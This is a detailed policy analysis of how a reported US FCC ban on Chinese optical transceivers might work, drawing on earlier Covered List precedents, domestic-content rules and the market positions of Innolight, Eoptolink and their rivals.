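Router makers fared best. Netgear and Adtran received approvals on April 14, and Amazon's eero followed eight days later. SpaceX didn't get approval for its Starlink routers until July 27, and the Taiwanese company ASUS waited until September 9, more than five months after the listing. The notice doesn't show when each company applied or which companies the government turned down, so it can't be used to work out how long a review takes or what share of applications succeed.

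Approvals have tended to broaden over time. Calix had approval for a single part number in May and for whole product classes by late July. Sagemcom's approval covered five named models in June and a broad class of gateways and routers in July. Nokia's went from one model to several product families in three days. Broader approvals would matter for transceivers because a maker may sell many variants of the same module for different distances and fiber types, so approval for one part number would be of limited use.

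About half of the 21 router makers are Taiwanese, and most of the others are American or European. The one approved robot maker, Husqvarna, is Swedish. TP-Link, a router brand that began in China, was still waiting for approval in September (Oberoi, 2026, *Another big name gets the green light to keep selling foreign-made routers*). DJI had no approval either. The entries apply to foreign-made products regardless of the maker's nationality, but so far companies from other countries have received approvals while the best-known Chinese brands have not. In late November, two more router approvals went to the Taiwanese companies EnGenius and Zyxel, which already had one (Telecompaper, *FCC awards conditional exemptions to Zyxel and EnGenius consumer routers*).

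Drone approvals, unlike router approvals, no longer expire on a fixed date. They were due to end on December 31, 2026, but since July they have lasted as long as the maker keeps to its plan for moving production to the United States and the government continues to vet the product. They also end if the maker turns out to have lied in its application.

The only overall cost estimate comes from an opponent, CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. CCIA (2026) puts the cost of the FCC's 2026 listings at $5.3 billion over five years, or about $7.7 billion if the agency adopts further rules it has proposed. The lower figure is close to the approved cost of removing Huawei and ZTE equipment from small carriers. The two figures measure different things, and CCIA has an interest in a high estimate, but the comparison suggests that keeping equipment out in advance isn't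 necessarily cheap.

### How far the precedents apply to transceivers

All four listings left authorized models on the market, and the transceiver ban will most likely do the same, since the draft reportedly makes a similar exception. The government will probably also change or clarify the first published text. The FCC or the Defense Department did so for three of the four listings within 23 days. Much about transceivers is open to dispute, including how to treat optics built into a switch chip. Buyers should probably not redesign a network around the wording of the first notice, but they can't safely ignore it while they wait for a correction.

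It is less clear whether the entry would cover all foreign modules or only Chinese ones. None of the four category listings singles out a country. If the FCC takes the same approach here, a Japanese supplier would need an exemption before it could sell a new model in the United States. The quickest router approval came 22 days after the listing, and the drone approvals took almost three months. To avoid a similar delay for non-Chinese makers, the FCC would have to write their exemption into the entry itself.

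A gap of that length matters little to someone buying a home router. Stores still sell the old models, dozens of brands compete, and last year's router works about as well as this year's. A hyperscaler building an AI cluster orders modules by the hundred thousand, after months of testing them with its own switches. Its new chips need the newest speed class, so the exemption for older models protects the company for a shorter time. It also can't apply for a conditional approval itself, because the process is for companies that produce the equipment. The Chinese supplier would have to apply and promise to manufacture in America.

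On the other hand, relief could be easier to arrange because the government would be dealing with only a handful of large buyers and suppliers, all of whom have lawyers in Washington. Intel's robot waiver is probably the best guide, since the FCC helped a big industrial company less than three months after a listing. But that waiver covered changes to a robot model the FCC had already authorized, and did not let anyone import a new model.

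The other big difference is that a transceiver is a part. The drone listing is the only one of the four that expressly covers components, so it is the best precedent for listing a part that buyers plug into a larger machine. It does not settle whether a machine can be imported with the part already installed. The FCC's components rule took effect on October 13, and within two weeks the agency had used it against two products containing chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. But that rule applies only to components from companies named on the Covered List, and the FCC made clear in August that listing inverters by place of production did not trigger its rules for named companies. If the FCC lists transceivers the same way, a foreign switch with Chinese modules already installed might still be allowed in, unless the new entry covers that case.

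A transceiver ban would also need to address software updates. The July waiver for inverters and robots covers updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers", wording that fits households better than data centers. If the FCC used the same wording for transceivers, it could be unclear whether operators were still permitted to install security fixes on the Chinese modules they were allowed to keep.

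## When a transceiver counts as Chinese

A Chinese company can assemble a module in Thailand, and an American company can build one around a Chinese laser. Whether a ban would cover either product depends on how the Covered List entry identifies a Chinese transceiver. The FCC could use any of three tests:

- A made-in-China test would cover modules from factories in China, whoever owns the factory.
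- A company test would cover modules from named Chinese makers and their affiliates, wherever the factory is.
- A foreign-made test would cover modules from every country except the United States, apart from those the government chose to exempt.

### What Reuters' sources described

Aaj News' *Trump administration plans ban on Chinese AI data center devices* (2026) is a reprint of a Reuters story. Most of the story refers to "Chinese" transceivers without defining the word. Near the end, it describes the foreign-made test, under which the FCC would ban imports of all new transceiver models and then exempt many non-Chinese suppliers, according to three of the four sources.

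Many later accounts omitted this detail. Tom's Hardware's *US mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech* and Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom* both described a ban on "Chinese-made" modules. Guancha reported that the FCC would bar all new models made in China while exempting many non-Chinese suppliers. That hardly makes sense, because a non-Chinese supplier would need an exemption only for modules it made in China. 南极土著, writing for the same site a day later, reported it correctly.

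The market research firm TrendForce called the criteria for a "Chinese manufacturer" unclear in a note carried by the electronics trade site I-Connect007. It suggested that they might depend on a company's nationality, its presence on the Covered List or the location of its factory.

Reuters' later wording was less precise. AsiaOne's *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026), a reprint of a November Reuters story, describes a plan to bar imports "from China", which taken literally would not cover goods from a Chinese company's factory in Thailand. The story a week later did not define "Chinese". The August passage deserves more weight because it describes the mechanism and gives the number of sources who confirmed it, but it is three months older, and the draft could have changed since.

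The foreign-made test also fits the FCC's recent practice. *The FCC's Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026), a note from the law firm Arnold & Porter, predicts that a transceiver listing would likely cover any foreign-produced module, including one designed in the United States and assembled abroad. This prediction is an inference from the four earlier category listings, not separate evidence about the draft.

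Under a foreign-made test, officials would still have to decide which suppliers count as Chinese in order to exempt "non-Chinese suppliers". They could go by headquarters, ownership or where the engineers are. Reuters' sources also said the exemption would cover "many" such suppliers, not all. 南极土著 expects a foreign-made test to have the widest reach and to leave the real decisions with US security departments.

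### What it means for a company to produce a module

Entries for companies such as Huawei cover equipment "produced by" them. According to 南极土著's summary of FCC guidance, a company counts as a producer if it controls or has substantial responsibility for a product's design, development, manufacture or assembly. One module can therefore have several producers. A listed company that designs a module is still a producer even if a contract factory in Vietnam assembles it and an American brand puts its label on it.

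Subsidiaries and affiliates count too. The Communications Act defines affiliates by common ownership or control, and treats any equity stake above 10% as ownership. A named company would have trouble avoiding the ban by using a foreign subsidiary or a new brand.

However, a company test applies only to named companies. If an entry covered only Innolight and Eoptolink, a smaller Chinese maker could keep introducing new models until a security body made a finding about that maker too.

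### The domestic-content test

If the test is whether a module is foreign-made, the FCC needs a rule for deciding which modules are American. Unlike the very strict router entry, the July 2026 entries for inverters and robots define "foreign-produced" as any product that doesn't qualify as a "domestic end product" under federal procurement rules. In *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices*, the law firm Wiley calls this a notable departure from the earlier listings.

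The procurement test is in section 25.101 of Title 48 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which tells agencies how to apply the Buy American statute. A product has to meet two conditions:

- A manufacturer makes it in the United States.
- Its American components account for more than 65% of the cost of all its components.

The 65% threshold applies to items delivered from 2024 through 2028. It rises to 75% for items delivered from 2029.

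Suppose a company assembles a module in Texas from $400 of parts, of which $240 are American:

240 / 400 = 60%

The module is foreign-produced, even though an American factory built it. If the company replaces $30 of imported parts with American ones, the result changes:

270 / 400 = 67.5%

The module now counts as domestic, but it would fail again in 2029, when more than $300 of the $400 would have to be American. The procurement rule sets the threshold by delivery date, whereas the FCC authorizes a model only once. A model authorized in 2028 would presumably keep its authorization, but a new variant in 2029 would have to meet the higher threshold.

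The rule's cost calculation includes import duties on parts but excludes the labor and other costs of final assembly. If a new 25% tariff added $32.50 to the $130 of foreign parts in the second module, the total would rise to $432.50 and the American share would fall to about 62%. The module would then count as foreign-produced, although nothing in it had changed.

The rule also treats a component as American if a factory in the United States makes it, wherever its parts come from. If a supplier in California mounts a $60 Chinese laser in a $100 optical assembly, and the module maker buys the finished assembly, all $100 counts as American.

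Fierce Network quotes the remark that "nobody is building [transceivers] in the U.S. at this point at any volume". If that is roughly right, a test based on whether a module is foreign-made would bar nearly every new module by default, and the exemptions would determine who could sell.

### What the off-the-shelf exception does

The regulation's exception for off-the-shelf goods could make the percentages irrelevant, but it is narrower than Morrison Foerster's summary makes it sound. The firm describes a domestic end product as one that meets the manufacturing and content conditions "or a product that is commercially available off the shelf". If the exception covered off-the-shelf goods made anywhere, a Chinese robot vacuum from an ordinary store would count as American, and the robot listing would achieve very little.

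For off-the-shelf products, the regulation waives only the component-cost condition, so they still have to be manufactured in the United States. Under this exception, both Texas modules in the example would count as domestic, the one with $240 of American parts as well as the one with $270. A module with no American parts would also qualify, as long as the work done in Texas amounted to manufacturing, a term the regulation doesn't define.

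The test does not depend on who owns the factory, so a Chinese company such as Innolight could open an assembly plant in Texas, ship in every part from China and sell modules that count as domestic.

A new transceiver probably couldn't use the exception, though. An off-the-shelf item must already sell in substantial quantities on the commercial market and be offered to the government without modification. A new model can't build up American sales before it has authorization, so it might not yet qualify when its maker applies. Sales abroad might help, but a module built to one hyperscaler's specifications might never qualify. Also, the waiver applies to government acquisitions, and a request for FCC authorization is not one.

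The security determination behind a transceiver entry could settle the matter simply by stating whether the exception applies. If it does, the foreign-made test depends mostly on where final assembly takes place. Otherwise, manufacturers also have to find American lasers and chips.

### The FCC's component rule

The components rule that the FCC adopted in July 2026 instead depends on who made the parts inside a device. The rule is in the order *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), also known as FCC 26-50. Before the rule, the FCC would refuse to authorize a new router made by Huawei but could authorize another company's router with a Huawei chip inside, which the FCC calls a loophole.

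The FCC now refuses a device partly made by a listed company if it would have refused the same device made entirely by that company, no matter who made the rest.

The rule covers only "logic-bearing" hardware components. The FCC's definition includes any physical part that uses digital techniques and timing signals faster than 9,000 pulses a second, as well as parts that use radio-frequency energy to process data. The FCC took almost all of this wording from its older definition of a digital device, and 9,000 cycles a second is the lowest frequency at which it regulates interference. The definition excludes housings, connectors, simple resistors and bare motors, though it would probably cover a motor's controller board.

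A modern optical transceiver almost certainly meets this definition, because its signal processor and microcontroller are digital and run far faster than the minimum. Several commenters, including David Feith and Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, gave optical transceivers as an example of logic-bearing hardware. The FCC cites their comments approvingly but makes no separate finding about transceivers.

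Chinese transceivers remain legal because the rule covers only components from companies on the Covered List, and Innolight and Eoptolink aren't on it. Innolight is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, but that does not trigger the rule.

The FCC had asked for comments on a much wider rule, which would have banned components from any company that a foreign adversary owns or controls, or that is subject to its jurisdiction. Any company based in China is subject to Chinese jurisdiction, so this rule would have kept Innolight's modules out of other companies' new devices. The FCC declined to adopt it "at this time", citing little support in the record and large practical problems, but left the question open. It also declined to cover software and firmware from listed companies.

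The narrower rule can still block some new transceivers today. Huawei's entry covers all its telecommunications equipment, so a new module with a processor from Huawei's HiSilicon would probably be ineligible, whether Innolight or an American company assembled it. According to Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*, there is no central list of the entities whose components trigger the rule, so makers have to identify them themselves.

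### Four hard cases

The table shows how the three tests apply to new models. The company column assumes that the entry names the Chinese maker involved, and the foreign-made column assumes that the domestic-content test from the July listings applies. The American module with a Chinese laser is assembled in the US.

| Product | Made-in-China test | Company test | Foreign-made test |
|---|---|---|---|
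| Chinese company's module from Thailand | Probably allowed | Barred | Barred unless exempted |
| American company's module from Malaysia | Allowed | Allowed | Barred until exempted, which is likely |
| American module with a Chinese laser | Allowed | Probably allowed | Depends on the cost of its foreign parts |
| Chinese module inside a Taiwanese switch | Probably allowed | Depends on whether the entry also covers switches | Probably allowed |

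The choice of test matters most for the Thai module, because Chinese makers already have factories in Southeast Asia. Under a made-in-China test they could supply the United States from there, although doing only the final assembly there might not be enough. Customs officers usually assign a product to the country where it last became a substantially different article. 南极土著 notes that the FCC has not generally adopted this approach and might also consider where engineers designed the module and who controls its firmware. A factory that only closed the case on kits from China would run some risk of having its modules counted as Chinese. A foreign-made test would cover the module whether it counted as Thai or Chinese.

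The main drawback of the foreign-made test is that it would cover products like the Malaysian module. The module would go on a list of national security risks, and the American company that sells it would need the government's permission to sell new versions in the United States. Reuters' sources expected many non-Chinese suppliers to get exemptions, so the product would probably reach the market eventually. But an exemption written into the list entry would let the company carry on as before, while a conditional approval would commit it to moving production to the United States.

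If a named Chinese company made the module's laser, the result under the company test depends on whether the component rule covers that laser. A bare laser chip turns current into light and has no program, so it is probably closer to the FCC's bare motor than to a controller board. A laser packaged with digital control circuits might be covered. The foreign-made test depends on cost. If the module has $400 of parts and the laser is the only foreign one, the laser has to cost less than $140, or less than $100 from 2029, for the module not to count as foreign-made.

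Some in Congress might want to bar this module in any case. The House Select Committee on China has urged the FCC to keep new China-linked transceivers out of American networks, according to AsiaOne. "Linked" has no fixed legal meaning and could cover an American module with one Chinese part. None of the three tests would bar a module just for having one Chinese part.

The Taiwanese switch is the hardest case. An entry that lists only transceivers does not obviously cover a switch, even one with 64 Chinese modules already in its sockets. The component rule wouldn't cover it under a made-in-China or foreign-made test, because neither test would put a company's name on the list.

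Even naming Innolight might not block the Taiwanese switch that contains its transceivers. If the entry covered all telecommunications equipment produced by Innolight, as Huawei's does, the FCC would refuse a switch made by Innolight and therefore the Taiwanese one too. If the entry covered only Innolight's transceivers, both switches would be legal. The component rule would then stop other companies from putting Innolight's digital parts in their own transceivers, but not from putting its transceivers in their switches. At least, that is the most natural reading of the examples in the FCC's order.

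The FCC and the importer could still disagree over whether a module already installed in other equipment needs its own authorization. The drafters could avoid the dispute by listing transceivers "and equipment containing them", but then every switch maker, American or foreign, would have to check where its modules came from.

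## What counts as a new model

In the four category listings so far, a model has counted as new if it had no FCC authorization on the day of the listing. For inverters and robots, that day was July 28, 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). An authorization covers every unit of a design, so a factory can keep making and shipping an old model for years. If the FCC used the same test for transceivers, Innolight could still sell American customers any number of its authorized 800G modules.

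Older models are exempt partly for a legal reason, which is that a company selling one has no new application for the FCC to refuse. The exemption doesn't follow from security concerns, since an older module can contain much the same microcontroller and firmware as its successor. Goel and colleagues describe it as a way for officials to phase in restrictions.

The transceiver draft may be stricter. According to Caijing, it exempts models that are both authorized and shipping in volume. Without the volume condition, a company could declare next year's modules compliant before the listing and then claim the exemption for them. Most transceivers probably reach the market through a supplier's declaration, which needs nobody's approval, and the Reuters report gave makers months of warning.

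To apply the condition, officials have to decide how many units count as volume, and by what date. Depending on what they decide, the first 1.6T modules could count as new or existing models. Cignal AI (2026), a market research firm, wrote on the day of the Reuters report that the meaning of "new" was unclear and that it did not expect the measure to stick.

### Changes that make an old model new

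An old model keeps its protection only if its maker doesn't change it. FCC rules normally let makers make small changes to an authorized device, called permissive changes, without a new authorization. The FCC (2025) barred these changes for listed equipment, even those that makers didn't have to report, in rules that took effect on December 26, 2025. In July 2026, the FCC clarified that the bar also applies if the change itself would bring a product under a listing.

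A faster module would almost certainly be a new model, because FCC rules already require a new grant when a maker changes a certified device's data rate. Once a module is on the list, its maker needs a waiver even for smaller changes, such as replacing a laser because the supplier has run out or rewriting the firmware so that the module works with a new switch. The maker can still sell the original version, but only while it can get the original parts, and laser materials are already scarce.

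A change can also bring a product under a ban that didn't previously apply to it. For example, the FCC says that if it certified a drone while the maker built it in the United States, the maker can't later move production abroad. Under a foreign-made test for transceivers, a company that assembled modules in Texas would face the same problem if it moved assembly to Malaysia, or if it switched to imported lasers and fell below the 65% threshold for American parts.

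So far the FCC has granted waivers for all four categories. Waivers for hardware changes took longer than those for software. AT&T received the first hardware waiver for routers 53 days after the listing, and the manufacturer Sercomm and the cable association NCTA followed in June. These waivers last a year and allow only limited changes. The FCC justified them by citing unavoidable parts shortages and the risk of disrupting people's broadband. A hyperscaler could easily argue that parts are short, but it would be harder to argue that restricting a private AI cluster would disrupt people's broadband. In an August 2026 notice, the FCC also proposed writing such waivers into its permanent rules.

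### The decision behind the September headlines

FCC 26-50, the July order that clarified the bar on changes, is also the basis for the September trade report that Chinese transceivers had avoided US curbs. That report, a DIGITIMES article by Lee and Cheng, opens with the order's components rule.

Five weeks earlier, the same newspaper had published an almost opposite reading of the order. In *FCC 26-50 extends US tech controls to chips, optical transceivers*, Li (2026) warned of new compliance risks for transceivers. Both articles are partly right, because the rule restricts some of the chips inside a transceiver but not the big Chinese transceiver makers.

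A Korean report was less accurate. Citing the South China Morning Post, *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (권, 2026) said that the final version of the rule had left transceivers out after reports of a possible import limit. But the FCC had adopted that version before the first of those reports, so there was nothing to leave out. The order could still hurt Chinese makers, because its bar on changes would apply to their older modules as soon as the FCC listed them.

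### How the FCC can stop imports of old models

Since October 2025 the FCC has had a procedure for ending imports and sales of models it has already authorized. Two of its offices publish a notice that identifies the equipment and gives reasons for the proposed limit. They take comments for at least 30 days and decide whether the limit serves the public interest, giving "particular weight" to the original security determination. The drone news site DroneXL (2026) calls the procedure "not a high bar". The authorization stays in place, so owners can keep using what they have.

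The FCC first completed the procedure on June 26, 2026, 91 days after the proposal, with *Prohibit the Importation and Marketing of Previously Authorized Covered Communications Equipment* (2026). The order took effect on July 16, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It applies to equipment that the FCC listed in 2024 or earlier and authorized before its 2022 rules, mostly from Huawei, ZTE and the other Chinese companies on the original list. For Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera, it stops imports only for certain sensitive uses. It does not apply to equipment listed in 2025 or 2026.

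The FCC left the old authorizations in force, so owners can legally keep operating the equipment. *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, wrongly describes the rules as retroactively revoking those authorizations.

A similar order for transceivers would be much harsher than the reported ban. Hytera asked the FCC to exempt spare parts and replacements, and the FCC refused because an exemption would "defeat the entire purpose" of the order. A data center operator could therefore keep its Chinese modules running but could not import a replacement of the same model when one failed. It would also have little time to stock up. The June order gave importers ten days from publication in the Federal Register, because the FCC feared that a longer delay would let them flood the market.

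The FCC would have trouble reusing its June reasoning, though. That reasoning relied partly on a comment from CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, that only a handful of companies made the equipment and that buyers had alternatives. Cignal AI estimates that Chinese companies earn roughly 60% of the world's revenue from optical components for data communications. The FCC is unlikely to stop imports of their older modules until other suppliers can replace much of that supply.

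The procedure would not take long. The FCC proposed limits on older drones 207 days after it listed them. If it listed transceivers on December 31, 2026, proposed limits after the same interval, and took another 91 days to issue an order, it could order an end to imports of old models in late October 2027. The agency has also proposed general time limits on authorizations, so those for old models could expire without a special order.

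### A ban on 3.2-terabit modules only

In October, Morgan Stanley told clients that the administration was considering banning only those Chinese transceivers that can carry 3.2 terabits per second. Reuters reported the note on November 11, and two of its sources confirmed that the threshold was under consideration. Morgan Stanley expected production of these modules to ramp up no earlier than 2028 and data centers to install them widely in 2029. Reuters said this threshold could avoid antagonizing American companies and Beijing, and would give US makers time to expand.

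The threshold would need to specify whether it counts one direction or both, because a 1.6T module carries 3.2 terabits when both are added together. Chinese makers could also keep selling much of the newest technology in a lower-capacity module. A 3.2T module might use eight lanes of 400 gigabits each, and a module with four of those lanes would carry 1.6 terabits and stay below the threshold.

The table compares this option with a ban on every new Chinese model. It rests on several assumptions:

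- The FCC publishes the ban by the end of 2026 and grants Chinese makers no conditional approvals.
- Today's 800G modules and the first 1.6T models count as old, and the FCC doesn't later stop their import.
- Morgan Stanley's dates are right. The entries for 2030 extrapolate from them.
- Buyers keep using pluggable modules.

| Year | Ban on every new Chinese model | Ban on Chinese 3.2T modules only |
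|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Blocks later 1.6T models and redesigned 800G modules. Old models still sell. | Blocks almost no purchases, since 3.2T modules are still in testing. |
| 2028 | Also blocks the first 3.2T modules from volume production. | Blocks those same 3.2T modules. New 1.6T models still sell. |
| 2029 | Blocks Chinese modules for clusters that use 3.2T. Old models serve repairs and slower links. | Blocks the same 3.2T modules. Chinese makers can offer new designs for slower links. |
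| 2030 | Blocks most of what a buyer would want for a new AI data center, as old models fall further behind. | Blocks most modules for the fastest links, but none for slower ones. |

Both versions treat 3.2T modules the same way. They differ most in 2027, when only the broad ban would affect many orders, and afterward on slower links. Suppose a hyperscaler needs a million modules in 2029. Say that 400,000 are 3.2T, and that half of the other 600,000 are models introduced after the ban. (These shares are only an illustration.) The narrow ban would stop it from buying 400,000 of them from Chinese makers. The broad ban would stop it from buying 700,000:

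400,000 + (600,000 / 2) = 700,000

The assumption about the first 1.6T models probably matters most. If they failed the volume test, the broad ban would block them from the first day, and buyers could get only 800G and slower modules from China in 2027. A delay in 3.2T production would matter more for the narrow ban, which would then have almost no effect until 2029 or later.

### Optics next to or inside the switch chip

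The assumption that buyers will keep using pluggable modules is also weak, because newer designs could take part of the market by the time 3.2T arrives. According to Wallstreetcn's September article, Innolight and Eoptolink are moving from selling modules to selling optical engines, which are the conversion parts without the pluggable housing. Optical engines go beside the switch chip (near-packaged optics) or into its package (co-packaged optics). Innolight is already testing a 3.2T engine.

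A ban on "transceivers" might cover engines if the FCC defined the term by function, but not if the definition required the device to be pluggable. In a note published by I-Connect007, TrendForce thought the restrictions could extend to both newer designs.

Even a definition by function might not stop these products at the border. An optical engine fixed to a circuit board or sealed in a chip package probably has no FCC authorization of its own, so the imported product is the switch or server that contains it. The same gap could let in a Taiwanese switch with Chinese modules in its sockets, but the importer has a better argument when the optics are built in, because they are no longer a separate product.

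Whether the FCC blocks near-packaged optics would depend largely on where a factory mounts the engines. If Innolight shipped loose engines to a plant in Texas, the FCC could treat them as transceivers and block new models. If a plant in Taiwan mounted the same engines on boards first, the FCC would probably allow them.

Google reportedly split its order for near-packaged modules between Innolight (60%) and Eoptolink (40%). A ban that covers only pluggable modules could therefore shift American buyers to near-packaged modules from the same two Chinese companies.

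Co-packaged optics would be even harder for the ban to cover. Nvidia has begun delivering co-packaged switches to major customers. Its named partners on them include TFC, a Chinese maker of optical parts, as well as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and two American companies. TFC has traditionally made passive parts, which guide light but do no computing. Even if the FCC listed TFC by name, the agency's components rule would not cover those parts, because they aren't logic-bearing.

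The rule would work better against engines with digital control circuits, though probably only if the FCC listed all of Innolight's telecommunications equipment and not just its transceivers.

Many co-packaged designs also keep the laser in a separate unit that technicians can unplug and replace. That unit supplies light but doesn't receive data, so it isn't a transceiver by either definition. The FCC would have to list lasers as well to keep out Chinese versions.

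## The Chinese suppliers and their American rivals

Any version of the ban would fall mainly on two companies, Zhongji Innolight and its rival Eoptolink. Together they supply most of the high-speed transceivers in American data centers, according to *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank.

### Innolight and Eoptolink

Innolight, based in Yantai in eastern China, sells 400G, 800G and 1.6T modules. The Wire China reports that its customers include Google, Nvidia, Alibaba and Huawei. The Star's *From optical modules to chips* (2026) puts its 2025 share of the world market at over 40% for 800G modules and between 50% and 70% for the newer 1.6T modules.

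Innolight's third-quarter revenue reached 27.8 billion yuan ($4.17 billion), 2.7 times that of a year earlier, according to DIGITIMES's *Zhongji InnoLight revenue and profit more than double in 3Q26* (2026). Net profit grew at about the same rate, to 8.6 billion yuan. Managers told investors on an October 29 call that 1.6T modules were the core driver of the quarter's growth, according to 金融界's *前三季度净利狂飙，中际旭创、新易盛增长211%、79%！光模块双雄市值蒸发超千亿* (2026). Innolight can therefore argue credibly that its first 1.6T models were already shipping in volume, which is reportedly one of the conditions for escaping the ban.

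Innolight earned 90% of its 2025 revenue outside China, and Cignal AI estimates that US hyperscalers account for over 60% of Innolight's business. The dependence is greater for fast modules. The leading Chinese makers earn more than 90% of their 800G and 1.6T revenue overseas, mostly from US hyperscalers, according to Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026). Counterpoint attributes this to US export controls, which keep the best AI chips from Chinese cloud companies and so lead them to build less dense clusters that need only 100G and 400G modules. The two companies would therefore have trouble selling in China the modules that a ban kept out of the US.

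Eoptolink, based in Chengdu, earned 78% of its 2024 revenue abroad. Its third-quarter revenue was 10.9 billion yuan (about $1.6 billion), up 80% from a year earlier, but profit fell 19% from the previous quarter. The company told investors that parts shortages had disrupted shipments. It also said that floods in Thailand had delayed customs clearance in September and pushed some revenue into October, but had not stopped production.

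Both companies make modules in China, Innolight mainly in Suzhou and Tongling and Eoptolink in Chengdu. They have also built high-volume lines in Thailand, where they often do the final assembly, optical alignment and testing for American orders. Innolight has reported delays from flooding there, and if a few weeks of bad weather can affect quarterly results, the Thai plants must already handle a large share of exports. Cignal AI says Chinese makers are also expanding in Indonesia, and that Innolight uses a separate brand, TeraHop, for its business outside China. Whether the ban would cover modules made in Thailand depends on how the FCC defines a Chinese module.

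The next tier of Chinese makers includes Accelink, HG Genuine, Source Photonics and Cambridge Industries Group. They are much smaller than Innolight but still sizeable. Accelink's third-quarter revenue was 5.07 billion yuan (about $760 million), according to 东方财富网's *Q3净利同比、环比双翻倍！全球光模块龙头光迅科技期内大赚7亿元 股东户数却下降两成* (2026).

### How much of the market is Chinese

Chinese companies make nearly two-thirds of the optical modules sold worldwide, according to Counterpoint. Their share of revenue is about 60%. Counterpoint also puts Innolight's share of 2025 data-center module revenue at 27%. News stories about the ban often cite the two-thirds figure, which counts units, alongside the 27%, which measures revenue.

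The gap between units and revenue gives a rough idea of relative prices. If Chinese makers sell 67% of the modules for 60% of the money, then:

Chinese modules: 60 / 67 = 0.90 of the average price

Other modules: 40 / 33 = 1.21 of the average price

On those figures, the average Chinese module costs about a quarter less than the average module from elsewhere. The mix of speeds and types may differ between the two groups, so a buyer wouldn't necessarily save a quarter on the same product.

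Cignal AI thought the 27% figure was too low and put Innolight at 34%. But its figure is for the first quarter of 2026, and its figure for a year earlier was 25%. A 2025 average of 27% would fit that trend fairly well, so most of the difference is probably because the two estimates cover different periods.

*Industry Overview*, a chapter of a draft Hong Kong listing document, gives a third set of figures, using data from the research firm Frost & Sullivan. It identifies the big suppliers only by letter, but their founding years and stock listings make them easy to recognize. The figures cover a wider market because they include modules for telecom networks.

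| Source | What it measures | Innolight | Eoptolink | Coherent | Lumentum | Applied Optoelectronics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint Research | Data-center module revenue, 2025 | 27% | Third place | 17% | 6% | Not given |
| *Industry Overview* | All module revenue, 2025 | 23.1% | 15.3% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Cignal AI | Data-center optical component revenue, first quarter of 2026 | 34% | 14% | Not given | Not given | 1% |

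Counterpoint ranks Coherent, an American company, second, while Frost & Sullivan puts Eoptolink there. Their figures for the Chinese share are similar. Frost & Sullivan gives the eight largest Chinese makers 57% of the whole market, and Counterpoint's figure for data centers is 60%. TrendForce, in the note that I-Connect007 carried, measured manufacturing capacity instead of sales and put the Chinese share at 56% for 2026.

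World shares probably understate how much American buyers depend on Innolight. Frost & Sullivan puts its 2025 module revenue at 37.5 billion yuan and the North American market at 61.8 billion. If 60% of Innolight's sales went to US hyperscalers, as Cignal AI's estimate suggests, then:

37.5 × 0.60 / 61.8 = 36%

That figure is rough because it combines two firms' estimates from slightly different periods. It would be higher if the North American total excluded telecom modules.

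### The American and Japanese parts inside Chinese modules

Many of the most advanced parts in an Innolight or Eoptolink module come from American and Japanese companies. Counterpoint reports that both companies buy their fastest signal processors from the American firms Broadcom and Marvell. They buy lasers and other optical chips from Lumentum and Coherent, also American, and from Japan's Mitsubishi Electric.

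Some modules use electro-absorption modulated lasers, or EMLs, which combine the laser and modulator on one chip. An 800G module of this kind typically needs eight EMLs, one for each lane. In silicon designs, one separate laser can feed several lanes. The average price of a 100G EML, according to Frost & Sullivan, rose from 48 yuan in 2023 to 58 yuan in 2025 because of shortages. At the 2025 price, eight would cost 464 yuan, or about $70.

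Signal processors are scarce too. Innolight told investors that it had signed long-term contracts, paid suppliers in advance and brought in new ones. It also owns shares in one of its suppliers, and recorded a loss of 620 million yuan in the third quarter when the shares fell in value.

Under the ban, some American chip companies would lose sales to their best customers, the Chinese module makers, at least at first. But they could sell the same lasers and processors to whoever assembled modules in place of the Chinese. The United States would not need a new source for these parts, but it would lack assembly capacity. Cignal AI judges that assembly, testing and factories that customers have already approved would be harder to expand than the supply of optical chips, even though lasers are already scarce.

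Assembly is difficult because the light has to pass from a tiny spot on a chip into the core of a glass fiber. A machine typically switches on the laser, moves a lens or fiber in small steps until the most light gets through, and fixes it in place with glue that must not shift as it hardens. The module also has to get rid of its heat, and the maker has to test it before shipping. Counterpoint compares Innolight to Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, and considers Innolight's skill at assembling modules in huge volumes a bigger advantage than cheap labor. The Star reports that Chinese makers have cut delivery times from 12 weeks to eight or fewer.

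### Can Coherent, Lumentum and Applied Optoelectronics replace them?

A Foundation for American Innovation report found that Coherent and Lumentum have competitive technology but don't produce enough to replace Chinese suppliers. Reuters cited the report in an August story, according to Guancha.

The foundation's May commentary supports the first half of the argument, that America depends on Chinese modules. The foundation counts eight Chinese companies among the world's ten largest suppliers (Frost & Sullivan and the research firm LightCounting each count seven) and reports that most of Innolight's and Eoptolink's foreign revenue comes from North America. It considers this dependence a weakness that Beijing could exploit, so it has little reason to exaggerate how hard Chinese suppliers are to replace, which makes its finding about scale somewhat more credible.

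Counterpoint estimates that Coherent and Lumentum together earn 23% of data-center module revenue. If both doubled their output, the addition would replace less than half of the Chinese suppliers' share. The reported ban would affect only part of that share, because it applies only to the US market and exempts older models. But Counterpoint expects that the two companies would lack the clean rooms, automated packaging lines and production yields to replace the two leading Chinese suppliers' volume within 12 to 24 months. Cignal AI also expects replacement to take years.

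Of the three American companies, only Coherent has a module business close to the size of Eoptolink's. It is expanding in Sherman, Texas, where it makes indium phosphide chips on six-inch wafers. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce (2026) signed a letter of intent to give the project up to $50 million. The company had already received about $20 million from Texas and local funds, according to Converge Digest.

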